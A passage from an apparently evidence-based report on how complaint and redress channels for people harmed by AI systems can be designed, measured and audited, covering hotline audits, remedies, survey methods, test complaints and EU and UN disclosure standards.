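In *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, Creutzfeldt and Bradford surveyed people who had recently taken complaints to ombudsman services in the UK. *Thinking Holistically About Procedural Justice in Alternative Dispute Resolution* (Bradford, Creutzfeldt and Steffek, 2023) reports that respondents' acceptance of a decision depended on both whether it favoured them and whether the procedure seemed fair. The two effects are hard to separate in a survey because people who win are more likely to call the procedure fair.

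The complainant's country matters too. Ombuds Research's *Book review* of a comparative study by Naomi Creutzfeldt notes that German complainants were more willing than British ones to accept a decision that went partly or wholly against them. A global platform shouldn't assume that people in every country will be equally willing to accept a refusal, even a well-designed one.

So a fair procedure probably makes a loss easier to accept. But these studies are mostly about accepting a decision, and they don't show that losers would bring another complaint to the channel. Acceptance is also good only if the decision was right. An Australian who paid a false debt under Robodebt because the official on the phone was kind would have been worse off than one who was angry enough to appeal.

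### Testing corporate hotlines

American public companies must give employees a way to report accounting problems anonymously. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested these hotlines by sending four inquiries to each of nearly 250 firms. One in five had an obstacle to reporting, such as a dead phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About 10% did not respond promptly.

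An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes some of the obstacles. One supposedly anonymous hotline accepted only emails from the company's own accounts. At another firm, the person who answered said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and say she could take an anonymous report after all. The sample came from large companies, which probably have better hotlines than small ones, and some firms hid their contact details behind a staff login, so Soltes couldn't test them. The one-in-five figure is therefore probably an underestimate for American public companies as a whole.

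A prompt reply was not necessarily reliable. In one inquiry, the writer said a city councillor had asked to use the company's car park for his child's school, and worried that the councillor might later influence planning decisions affecting the company. Most firms asked for more information. Of the 46 that answered outright, about half said yes and half said no. One called it a way to support the community, while another said its anti-bribery policy specifically prohibited it. Soltes never supplied further details, so the test couldn't show how a full investigation would end.

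The audit is strong evidence about access, and it suggests that AI companies should check their own forms and phone numbers, which they can do in an afternoon. An employee who finds a dead link may well lose confidence in the company, but the audit didn't measure employees' trust.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from NAVEX, which runs hotlines. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

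Stubben and Welch gave the size of the association in an earlier version of their paper, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Hotline use one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

Companies with more reports have fewer lawsuits, though one would expect them to have more if reports simply reflected the amount of misconduct. Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers fix problems before they reach a court. That is plausible, but well-run companies may both encourage reports and behave better. The earlier version of their paper found that companies with busier hotlines were more profitable, and that companies with weaker governance used theirs less. Statistical controls can't fully remove such differences.

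A fall in lawsuits also benefits the company, and it isn't clear that the people who complained were better off, since some may have given up without getting their problem fixed. The subject matter is different too, with about 55% of the reports concerning personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8% concerning workplace safety. Still, the study gives AI companies good reason not to treat a rise in complaints as bad news, and gives outsiders good reason not to punish a company merely for receiving many.

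### Five features one at a time

#### Independence

There is little evidence on whether people trust an independent channel more. According to the review by Ombuds Research, British users of private-sector ombudsmen trusted them more than users of public-sector ombudsmen trusted theirs. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because the first group was complaining about businesses and the second about public bodies.

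*When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found in two laboratory studies that how much people wanted to speak depended on characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance. The choice of reviewer therefore probably matters, but this doesn't show that an outside reviewer would bring in more complaints.

Companies can also appear independent easily. Soltes found that more than 90% of the firms in his sample used an outside contractor to run their hotline. The contractor takes the report and passes it to the company, which then investigates itself. Even the benefit of outsourcing is in doubt, since Soltes cites research from 1999 that advised companies to keep reporting in-house. None of these studies compared channels that differed only in whether the decision-maker was inside or outside the company. The main argument for independence is that it may produce better decisions, which matter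 to a complainant whether or not she trusts the reviewer beforehand.

#### Speed

The marketing studies usually combine speed with ease of use, so their modest correlation of .23 with satisfaction reflects both. The studies didn't measure trust or whether people complained again. A quick response can be worthless if no one has considered the appeal, as Mary Louis found when the property company refused hers in four minutes.

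The effect would probably be larger where delay itself causes harm, such as when intimate images stay online. None of these experiments tested anything more urgent than an extra week's wait for a refund, which does a customer little harm by comparison.

#### Feedback

The evidence here comes from ombudsman users. Creutzfeldt's *Trusting the middle-man* found that people placed great importance on their first contact with staff and often arrived with unrealistic expectations, shaped by their earlier attempts to complain. It concluded that telling people early what to expect and keeping in regular contact affects whether they accept the outcome. *How do complainants experience the ombuds procedure?* also links trust to being heard, having a voice and, above all, first impressions.

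Feedback is one of the few features that have some link to stated trust, though only in surveys. Trust may also affect how people remember the feedback, since someone who trusted the ombudsman from the start might remember the first phone call more warmly. The research doesn't show whether better feedback leads more people to complain.

Companies often withhold the information complainants most want. Several firms told Soltes that they would not reveal what they had done after an investigation, which he attributes to worries about litigation and privacy. Privacy is a fair reason not to tell one employee how the company disciplined another, but a much weaker one when the fault lies in software. Unless the details would help people misuse the product, an AI company could tell a complainant that it had found and fixed an error without exposing anyone.

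#### Anonymity

Many people choose anonymity when they can. In *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, the employment lawyer Gregory Keating cites NAVEX's 2025 benchmark of more than two million reports to over 4,000 organisations. About 52% of the American reports were anonymous. He also cites a 2026 report from Ethico, another hotline company, which found that the number of people giving their names fell 5%, the largest single-year drop it had recorded.

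Keating thinks fear of retaliation explains the trend. It may, but the share of anonymous reports is a poor measure of fear because it can also rise when more people use the channel. Suppose a company receives 50 named reports and 50 anonymous ones. If ten people who would have stayed silent now report anonymously, the anonymous share rises from 50% to almost 55%, even though nobody has become more afraid.

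Direct evidence that anonymity increases reporting is mixed. Soltes mentions psychological research suggesting that it does, but *Influences on students' decisions to report cheating* observed actual reports in a laboratory and found no significant difference between anonymous and named channels. Reporting rates were high and no student risked losing a job, so most may have been willing to report even without anonymity. Students did report more cheating when their reward depended on the group's scores than when it depended on their own.

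People's stated intentions don't reliably predict whether they will report misconduct. In a survey by the company Ethisphere that Keating cites, 93% of employees said they were inclined to report misconduct, but only 50% did. A company that asked staff whether they would use its anonymous channel would probably greatly overestimate how many would.

Anonymity also has drawbacks. Keating notes that anonymous reports are harder to investigate and that companies confirm fewer of them. Some firms give this as a reason for discouraging anonymity, and Soltes found such language in the codes of conduct of 13% of his sample. Firms with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to use it, which is worrying, though it doesn't prove that they wanted to hide anything. For an engineer reporting her own employer, the protection may well be worth a slower inquiry, but anonymity isn't an option for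 a tenant who has to give her name to get a flat.

#### The remedy

Of the five features, compensation has the best experimental support, at least as a predictor of satisfaction. Few studies have tested whether it makes people trust the channel or use it again. The marketing studies are mostly about purchases, where a refund nearly undoes the harm, but many people harmed by AI want something that money can't provide.

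Studies of other harms suggest what people harmed by AI systems might want from redress. Vincent, Young and Phillips (1994) surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were suing over medical care in Britain. Besides compensation, they wanted an explanation, somebody to take responsibility, and changes to protect other patients. Patients who never went to a lawyer may have cared even less about money. Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2021) surveyed 573 Americans about online harassment and found that they supported apologies, removing the content and banning the offender, but were averse to mediation. A company that offered a deepfake victim a mediated conversation with the man who made the image could easily make things worse.

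Preferences also differ between countries. In Creutzfeldt's research, German complainants cared more about getting their money back, while British complainants cared more about preventing the same thing from happening to others. Designers can't assume that everyone who files the same form wants the same result, but they could easily ask complainants what they want.

The best data on AI harm cover what organisations do after causing it. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from a public repository compiled by volunteers. They did not ask the harmed people what they wanted, so their figures can only be compared with preferences measured elsewhere.

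| What followed the incident | Share of the 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| A public statement from whoever was responsible | 51% |
| An investigation | 34% |
| Legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or a product recall | 11% |
| A change to the system's design | 11% |
| Punishment, such as a fine | 11% |
| A change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |

Companies issued statements far more often than they paid compensation. The 51% figure for statements overstates how often companies acknowledged harm, because it includes denials as well as apologies. Xiao and colleagues count 25% of incidents as having some remedy, but this includes fines and prosecutions, which give nothing to the person harmed.

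The figures are rough. The repository relies mainly on news reports, so it misses unpublicized settlements and overrepresents famous cases. A language model coded the actions and matched human coders on 87% of them in a test sample. That is respectable overall but leaves real doubt about the figure for compensation, which is rare. None of these errors seems large enough to reverse the gap between statements and payments.

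Even a substantial remedy may not restore trust. Xiao and colleagues cite research by Ehsan and colleagues (2022) showing that an algorithm can keep damaging trust in an institution after the institution stops using it. A company that fixes a system shouldn't expect the people it harmed to come back at once. It also shouldn't promise a remedy it won't enforce. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire (2023)*, a laboratory study, warns that when punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant, a reporting system can do more harm than good by creating a false impression that the rules are working.

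### How the evidence compares

The ratings below are judgements of how well each finding supports a claim about trust. A feature may still be worth having if the evidence linking it to trust is weak, for example because it protects employees from retaliation.

| Feature | Best evidence | What it predicted | Strength | Tested in an AI channel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to speak | Laboratory experiments | Perceived fairness, though it can backfire when people feel ignored | Strong for fairness, weak for trust | Yes, with mixed results. It helped in an imagined loan decision but not in an experiment on social media appeals |
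| Respectful treatment | Meta-analysis of customer complaints | Overall satisfaction | Moderate for satisfaction, weak for trust | No |
| Remedy | Meta-analysis that includes many experiments | Satisfaction with handling | Strong for satisfaction, weak for trust | No. Xiao and colleagues counted remedies but not their effects |
| Speed and ease | Meta-analysis that includes many experiments | Satisfaction, modestly | Moderate for satisfaction, untested for trust | Not for trust. The test of X timed removals only |
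| Feedback | Surveys of ombudsman users | Acceptance of decisions and stated trust | Weak | Partly. Explanations made people more satisfied with the information they got about a loan decision |
| Independence | Survey comparing types of ombudsman | Stated trust, but independence was not isolated | Very weak | No |
| Anonymity | A laboratory experiment and hotline records | No clear effect on reporting, though about half of American hotline users choose it | Weak and mixed | No |
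| Working contact details | Audit of corporate hotlines | Whether a report gets through | Strong for access, untested for trust | For access only. Journalists looked for reporting forms on 16 platforms |

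## How to measure an AI redress channel

Most AI companies could say today how many complaints they received last year. That number is a poor guide to how well a channel works, because it depends on two things at once:

complaints = people harmed × reporting rate

A rise in complaints can mean that a company harmed more people, or that more of the people it harmed thought complaining was worth the trouble. A company can also reduce the number of complaints it receives by hiding the form.

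### Two companies with the same number of complaints

Suppose two companies each have a million users, and each received 1,000 complaints last year, one per complainant.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People harmed | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 2% |
| Harmed people in a random survey of 10,000 users | about 20 | about 500 |
| Of those, people who had complained | about 10 | about 10 |

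A rise in complaints can mean that a company harmed more people or that a larger share of those it harmed complained. Suppose Company A harmed 2,000 people and half of them complained, while Company B harmed 50,000 and 2% complained. Each received 1,000 complaints. If both counts rise by 50% the next year, to 1,500, Company A may have harmed 1,000 more people, while Company B may have harmed no more than before but persuaded 3% of them to complain.

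The survey can distinguish the two companies because it also includes people who never complained. Its estimate for Company A would be rough, since 10 complainants out of 20 harmed people is compatible with a reporting rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. But the estimate for Company B would fall between about 1% and 4%, so Company A's rate would still be clearly higher.

*Getting the whole story*, an article on patient safety, explains that incident reports by hospital staff often reflect the hospital's reporting culture rather than its actual pattern of unsafe care. Regulators in England have nonetheless used such reports to assess hospitals, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015). Counts of AI incidents have a similar problem. An editor at the AI Incident Database told TIME that its rising count partly reflects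 closer media attention.

People who run complaint procedures for mines and factories often see a low number of complaints as a warning. NomoGaia (2026), a human rights organisation, lists very few claims as a clear sign that a channel is underfunded, and says the most likely reason for so few is that nobody has heard of the channel. CAO, which handles complaints about projects that the World Bank Group's private-sector arms support, says more complaints can indicate trust.

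### Surveying people about harm

The gap between harms and reports can be large, as it was on Instagram. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), submitted to the US Senate, includes figures that Bejar sent to Facebook's executives in 2021, while he was a consultant to Instagram. In surveys, 51% of users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down, so reporting worked for about one in 5,000 people who had a bad experience.

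The 51% probably comes from a survey described in slides by Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit. Instagram asked each user in a random sample about five problems from a list of 22, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the past seven days. But the list included app crashes and too many adverts as well as unwanted sexual advances. Few people would file a report about too many adverts, so the reporting rate for serious harms was probably higher than 1%. A survey should give a separate rate for each kind of harm.

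Surveys can also be wrong. Instagram's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised this to 13%. A company that publishes a reporting rate should publish the survey questions and margin of error with it.

A survey of users would miss a woman whose face appears in a deepfake on a site she has never visited. To find people like her, researchers have to sample the whole population, as *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) did in several countries through the polling company YouGov. It told people the topic at the start, let them opt out or answer "prefer not to say" to any question about abuse, and gave them details of support services at the end. Such surveys are expensive for rare harms. If one person in 1,000 has suffered a given harm, a sample of 10,000 will include about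 ten victims, which is too few for a useful reporting rate.

### Eight indicators

Once someone complains, the company's own records can supply several indicators. Others require asking the complainant.

| Indicator | How to compute it | How a company could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | Harmed people who complained ÷ all harmed people in a survey | Define harm narrowly, or survey only current users |
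| Time to first human reply | Median time from filing to the first message that a person wrote about the case, counting unanswered cases as still waiting | Have staff send a quick line with no content |
| Closed without contact | Closed cases in which the complainant and a member of staff never had an exchange ÷ all closed cases | Leave dead cases open |
| Withdrawal rate | Cases in which the complainant withdrew or stopped replying ÷ all cases opened | Record withdrawals as "resolved" |
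| Reversal rate | Appeals that changed the first decision ÷ all appeals decided | Reclassify appeals as "invalid", or settle the embarrassing ones first |
| Remedy delivered | Complainants who confirm that they received the promised remedy ÷ all complainants who were due one | Promise less |
| Retaliation reported | Complainants who say they suffered for complaining ÷ all complainants surveyed | Ask too early, or let managers see the answers |
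| Trust gap | Average trust among complainants who won − average among those who lost | Disappoint the winners |

Many misleading metrics for redress channels work by changing which complaints are counted. Suppose staff answer 40 of 100 complaints within ten hours and never answer the other 60. The median response time for answered complaints is under ten hours. For all 100 complaints, there is no median to report, because more than half of the complainants are still waiting. The company should publish the share still waiting after 30 days alongside the median for answered complaints.

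Automattic's *Report Appeals* records 161 appeals filed in the first half of 2025 by people who disagreed with how the social network Tumblr had handled their reports. Tumblr approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid. The reversal rate is zero whether it is calculated from all 161 appeals or only the two valid ones, but two decisions are too few to show much about how Tumblr treats valid appeals. The important figure is the 99% of appeals that Tumblr classed as invalid, and readers would need to know why it did so.

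Reversal and withdrawal rates are both ambiguous, as the Medicare and Title IX figures showed. An auditor should also check a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, and someone outside the company should ask people why they withdrew.

A company's own report that it remedied a complaint isn't enough evidence that it did. A commentary published by LSE warns that counts of "solved" grievances can be invalid because employees often give false attestations. Bejar's team at Facebook found that the best way to measure a support tool was to ask people, "Did you get help with what you needed?" More than 90% of the problems that users reported did not break Facebook's rules, so a company that counted only removals would have recorded nearly all of those users as having no valid complaint.

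Bejar also reports that after the team rewrote its reporting tool in language tested with teenagers and offered help suited to each problem, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new version had more steps. Bejar led the work, and this was a comparison over time, not an experiment, but the change is large.

The trust gap between people who win and lose their complaints needs the most careful reading, because it can be small when both groups distrust the company. Suppose winners at one company average 4.1 on a five-point trust scale and losers average 3.3, a gap of 0.8. At another company, winners average 2.0 and losers 1.9, a gap of only 0.1. Companies should therefore publish both averages. They should also ask about trust when people file, since those who already trusted the company may be more likely to win or to answer the survey.

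If no one reports retaliation, it may be because people are too frightened to report it. An independent body should ask people who used the channel whether they faced retaliation, several months after their cases close, and include those who have left the company or lost their accounts.

Bejar writes that Meta uses measurements to decide how many people work on a problem, so employees will try to improve whatever number the company chooses. Letting an auditor read a random sample of case files would make most of the tricks in the table much riskier.

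### Test complaints

Researchers or auditors file test complaints to see how a channel responds. These can detect problems that a company's records miss, such as when people can't find the form or their message is lost.

Researchers can also examine a channel from outside with less effort. Experts can inspect the forms, as *Reporting Revenge Porn* did for social networks, image and video hosts, forums and pornographic sites. Researchers can also watch ordinary people try to use the forms. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* mentions a study in which volunteers tried to report intimate images and ran into obstacles. But researchers can see how a company responds to a complaint only if one is submitted.

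Before filing any complaints, testers should write down what counts as success and how long they will wait. A test of an AI company's support desk might use 50 invented users who each report that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Success could mean that a person replies within 14 days and addresses the advice. The testers should vary the wording, spread the complaints over several weeks and send them from unrelated accounts. Otherwise the company may spot the test, or one employee may handle all 50 together.

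If all 50 test complaints fail, the success rate could still be above zero. When each complaint has a chance p of success, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Test result | True success rate, with 95% confidence |
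|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | Below 45% |
| 0 of 25 | Below 11% |
| 0 of 50 | Below 6% |
| 20 of 50 | Between 26% and 55% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. The 25 nudity reports that X ignored were about posts from only five accounts. If X treated each account's posts as one case, the audit had only five independent tests, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 11% to 45%. Small tests can reveal that a channel almost never works, but they can't reliably show which of two mediocre channels is better. Testers would need to send each company roughly 100 complaints to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one.

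Test complaints also take staff time away from real ones, and the delay could do serious harm in a queue for intimate images or suicidal users. Some forms require a signed statement, so submitting a fake complaint may be unlawful. Researchers should get approval from an ethics board and use no more complaints than the calculation requires. They should never accuse a real person, and should tell the company afterwards so that it can remove the tests from its statistics. A regulator could solve the legal problem by authorising the tests itself.

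Test complaints are also limited because a tester already knows what to report and where. They can't replace the research Fontana and colleagues call for on how victims come across AI-generated sexual images and report them.

### A questionnaire for people harmed by AI

The Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) could help measure whether complainants felt betrayed, which company records and tests don't show. According to *The Insidiousness of Institutional Betrayal*, most studies that use the IBQ adapt it in some way.

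The items below are an untested proposal. Each pairs a question for the complainant with something an auditor could check.

| IBQ item | Proposed AI version: "Did the company…" | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking proactive steps to prevent the experience | leave a problem in place that other people had already reported? | Dates of earlier complaints about the same fault |
| Making it difficult to report | make it hard to find or use a way to complain? | Whether someone without an account can submit the form |
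| Responding inadequately | reply without dealing with what you had reported? | Whether the reply mentions the facts of the case |
| Denying the experience | tell you it had not happened without looking into it? | Whether staff opened the relevant logs |
| Covering up the experience | withhold or delete records that you needed? | Whether it kept the records and supplied them on request |
| Punishing the person for reporting | restrict your account or treat you worse because you complained? | Account restrictions after a complaint, compared with similar users who did not complain |

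Complainants may not know the answer to some of these questions. For example, they will rarely find out that a company ignored earlier complaints, so the form needs a "don't know" option. It also needs "not applicable", which Smidt and colleagues offered in *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal*. The last four items should be scored separately, and only for people who complained. Otherwise people who never complained will seem to have suffered less betrayal.

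*Isn't high school bad enough already?* replaced yes-or-no answers with a scale from "very false" to "very true". Such a scale picks up milder problems, but an auditor can more easily check a "yes" against a case file.

#### Checking that the questionnaire works

First, a few dozen people who have complained about AI systems should answer the questions aloud and explain what they think each one means. Someone who was refused a flat may not know whether "the company" means the landlord or the firm that scored the application, so the form should specify which.

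The next step is to give the questionnaire to a larger sample, and then to a second one to see whether the results hold. Gena Dufour followed this order in *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire*, with 310 students at one Canadian university and then 412 women studying across Canada. She predicted that fear of institutional betrayal would be strongly related to low trust in the university and a belief that its procedures were unfair, but only weakly to general anxiety. The AI questionnaire should pass a similar test. It should also measure something other than disappointment, so people who lost but received a careful answer should score lower than people who lost and heard nothing.

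Dufour also checked whether her items measured one underlying attitude. That check suits a scale of fear better than a checklist like the IBQ, in which different studies have found one, two or three groups of items.

The most informative way to check the questionnaire is to compare people's answers with their case files. If many people say nobody dealt with their problem but the files contain detailed replies, either the question is unclear or the replies are not reaching them. Researchers should also check whether scores predict what people do later, such as dropping a complaint or staying silent after another harm. If they don't, the questionnaire is little more useful than asking people whether they were satisfied.

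### Finding out what causes trust

A company could test whether better acknowledgements stop people withdrawing complaints by randomising who receives them. For a few months, software could randomly assign each new complainant to either the usual automatic receipt or a message that names the person handling the case, gives a date for the next update and lists the possible outcomes. Without randomisation, a fall in withdrawals after the message changed might have another cause, such as the company fixing a product that was producing hopeless complaints.

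If 30% of complainants usually withdraw, the company would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. A large platform receives that many complaints in hours, but a tenant-screening firm might need years. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they opened the message.

Withdrawals could fall just because a friendly message persuades people to wait for a remedy that never comes. The company should also track how many remedies it delivers, how many decisions are correct, how long decisions take, and how much people trust the channel before and after a decision. If withdrawals fall but remedies don't rise, the message has probably increased people's trust without making the channel more trustworthy.

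A company can't test independent review in quite the same way, because part of the review's value is its reputation among people who haven't complained yet. The company could instead introduce the review country by country. If it operates in 12 countries, it might start in three, chosen at random, and add three more every six months. Researchers would compare countries that have the review with countries that don't have it yet over the same period, so that a scandal or a new model affecting every country doesn't distort the result. The main outcome would be the reporting rate from a harm survey.

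A modest effect on trust would be hard to detect in a study that introduces the channel in only 12 countries at different times. People in countries still waiting for the channel may hear about it and come to trust it early, which would make the effect look smaller. Because a channel's reputation takes time to reflect its performance, the study should continue for at least a year after the last country joins.

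Technology companies already know how to run such studies. Instagram gave its 2021 survey both to ordinary users and to a holdout group that had not received some of its recent changes. It chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worry about data privacy. It is technically possible for a company to test a complaint channel this way, but it should not leave to chance whether someone gets urgent help, such as the removal of an intimate image.

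### What companies must publish and what the UN expects

The main disclosure rules come from the EU's Digital Services Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives online services a common template for their transparency reports. The first reports using it were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a broader standard, sets eight criteria for effective complaint procedures outside the courts. The last applies to procedures that companies help run. *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, from the UN's B-Tech project, recommends the criteria for technology companies. The table matches these criteria with the indicators above, though the matches are a matter of judgement.

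| UN criterion | What it asks for | Closest indicators | Closest figure in the EU template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust the channel, and it answers for its fairness | Trust gap, reversal rate | Decisions upheld and reversed |
| Accessible | Users know about it and get help with barriers, including fear of reprisal | Reporting rate, retaliation reported | Number of complaints |
| Predictable | Clear stages, time frames and possible outcomes | Time to first human reply | Median time to a decision |
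| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need | Withdrawal rate, loosely | None |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public about performance | Closed without contact | The report itself |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies respect human rights | Remedy delivered, in part | Share of outside bodies' reversals that the platform carried out |
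| A source of continuous learning | Complaints lead to improvements | None | None |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults users and seeks agreed solutions | None | None |

The template allows some of the tricks described earlier. When a platform calculates its median time to take action, it may exclude notices it decided not to act on. It can also exclude complaints that ended without a decision from its median decision time. Those complaints are counted under "decisions omitted", which could group complainants who gave up with those who reached a settlement.

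Before the template took effect, *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025) objected that platforms' median takedown times ignored how long illegal content circulated before anyone reported it, and that outsiders could not check the underlying data. The template fixes neither problem. It has a category for nonconsensual deepfakes, so researchers can now see how many notices about such deepfakes a platform received. But it covers only online services such as platforms and search engines, so a company that scores tenants doesn't have to fill it in.

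The UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2021) suggests publishing a complaint procedure's outcomes, its average duration, how satisfied people were, and how many complaints it rejected and why. The principles are not binding, though, and they set no thresholds, so a company can call its channel "accessible" without stating a reporting rate. In a 2020 report, the United Nations found that few complaint procedures run by companies and other private bodies were fulfilling their intended role.

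The UN criteria also cover things the eight indicators miss. A remedy can arrive on time and still be inadequate, and someone who knows the law has to read the case to find out. The principles add that a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone, so an independent third party should decide when the two sides can't agree. Continuous learning would be easier to measure, because a company could publish how many faults complainants had found, how long each took to fix, and whether it then corrected the same error for people who had never complained.
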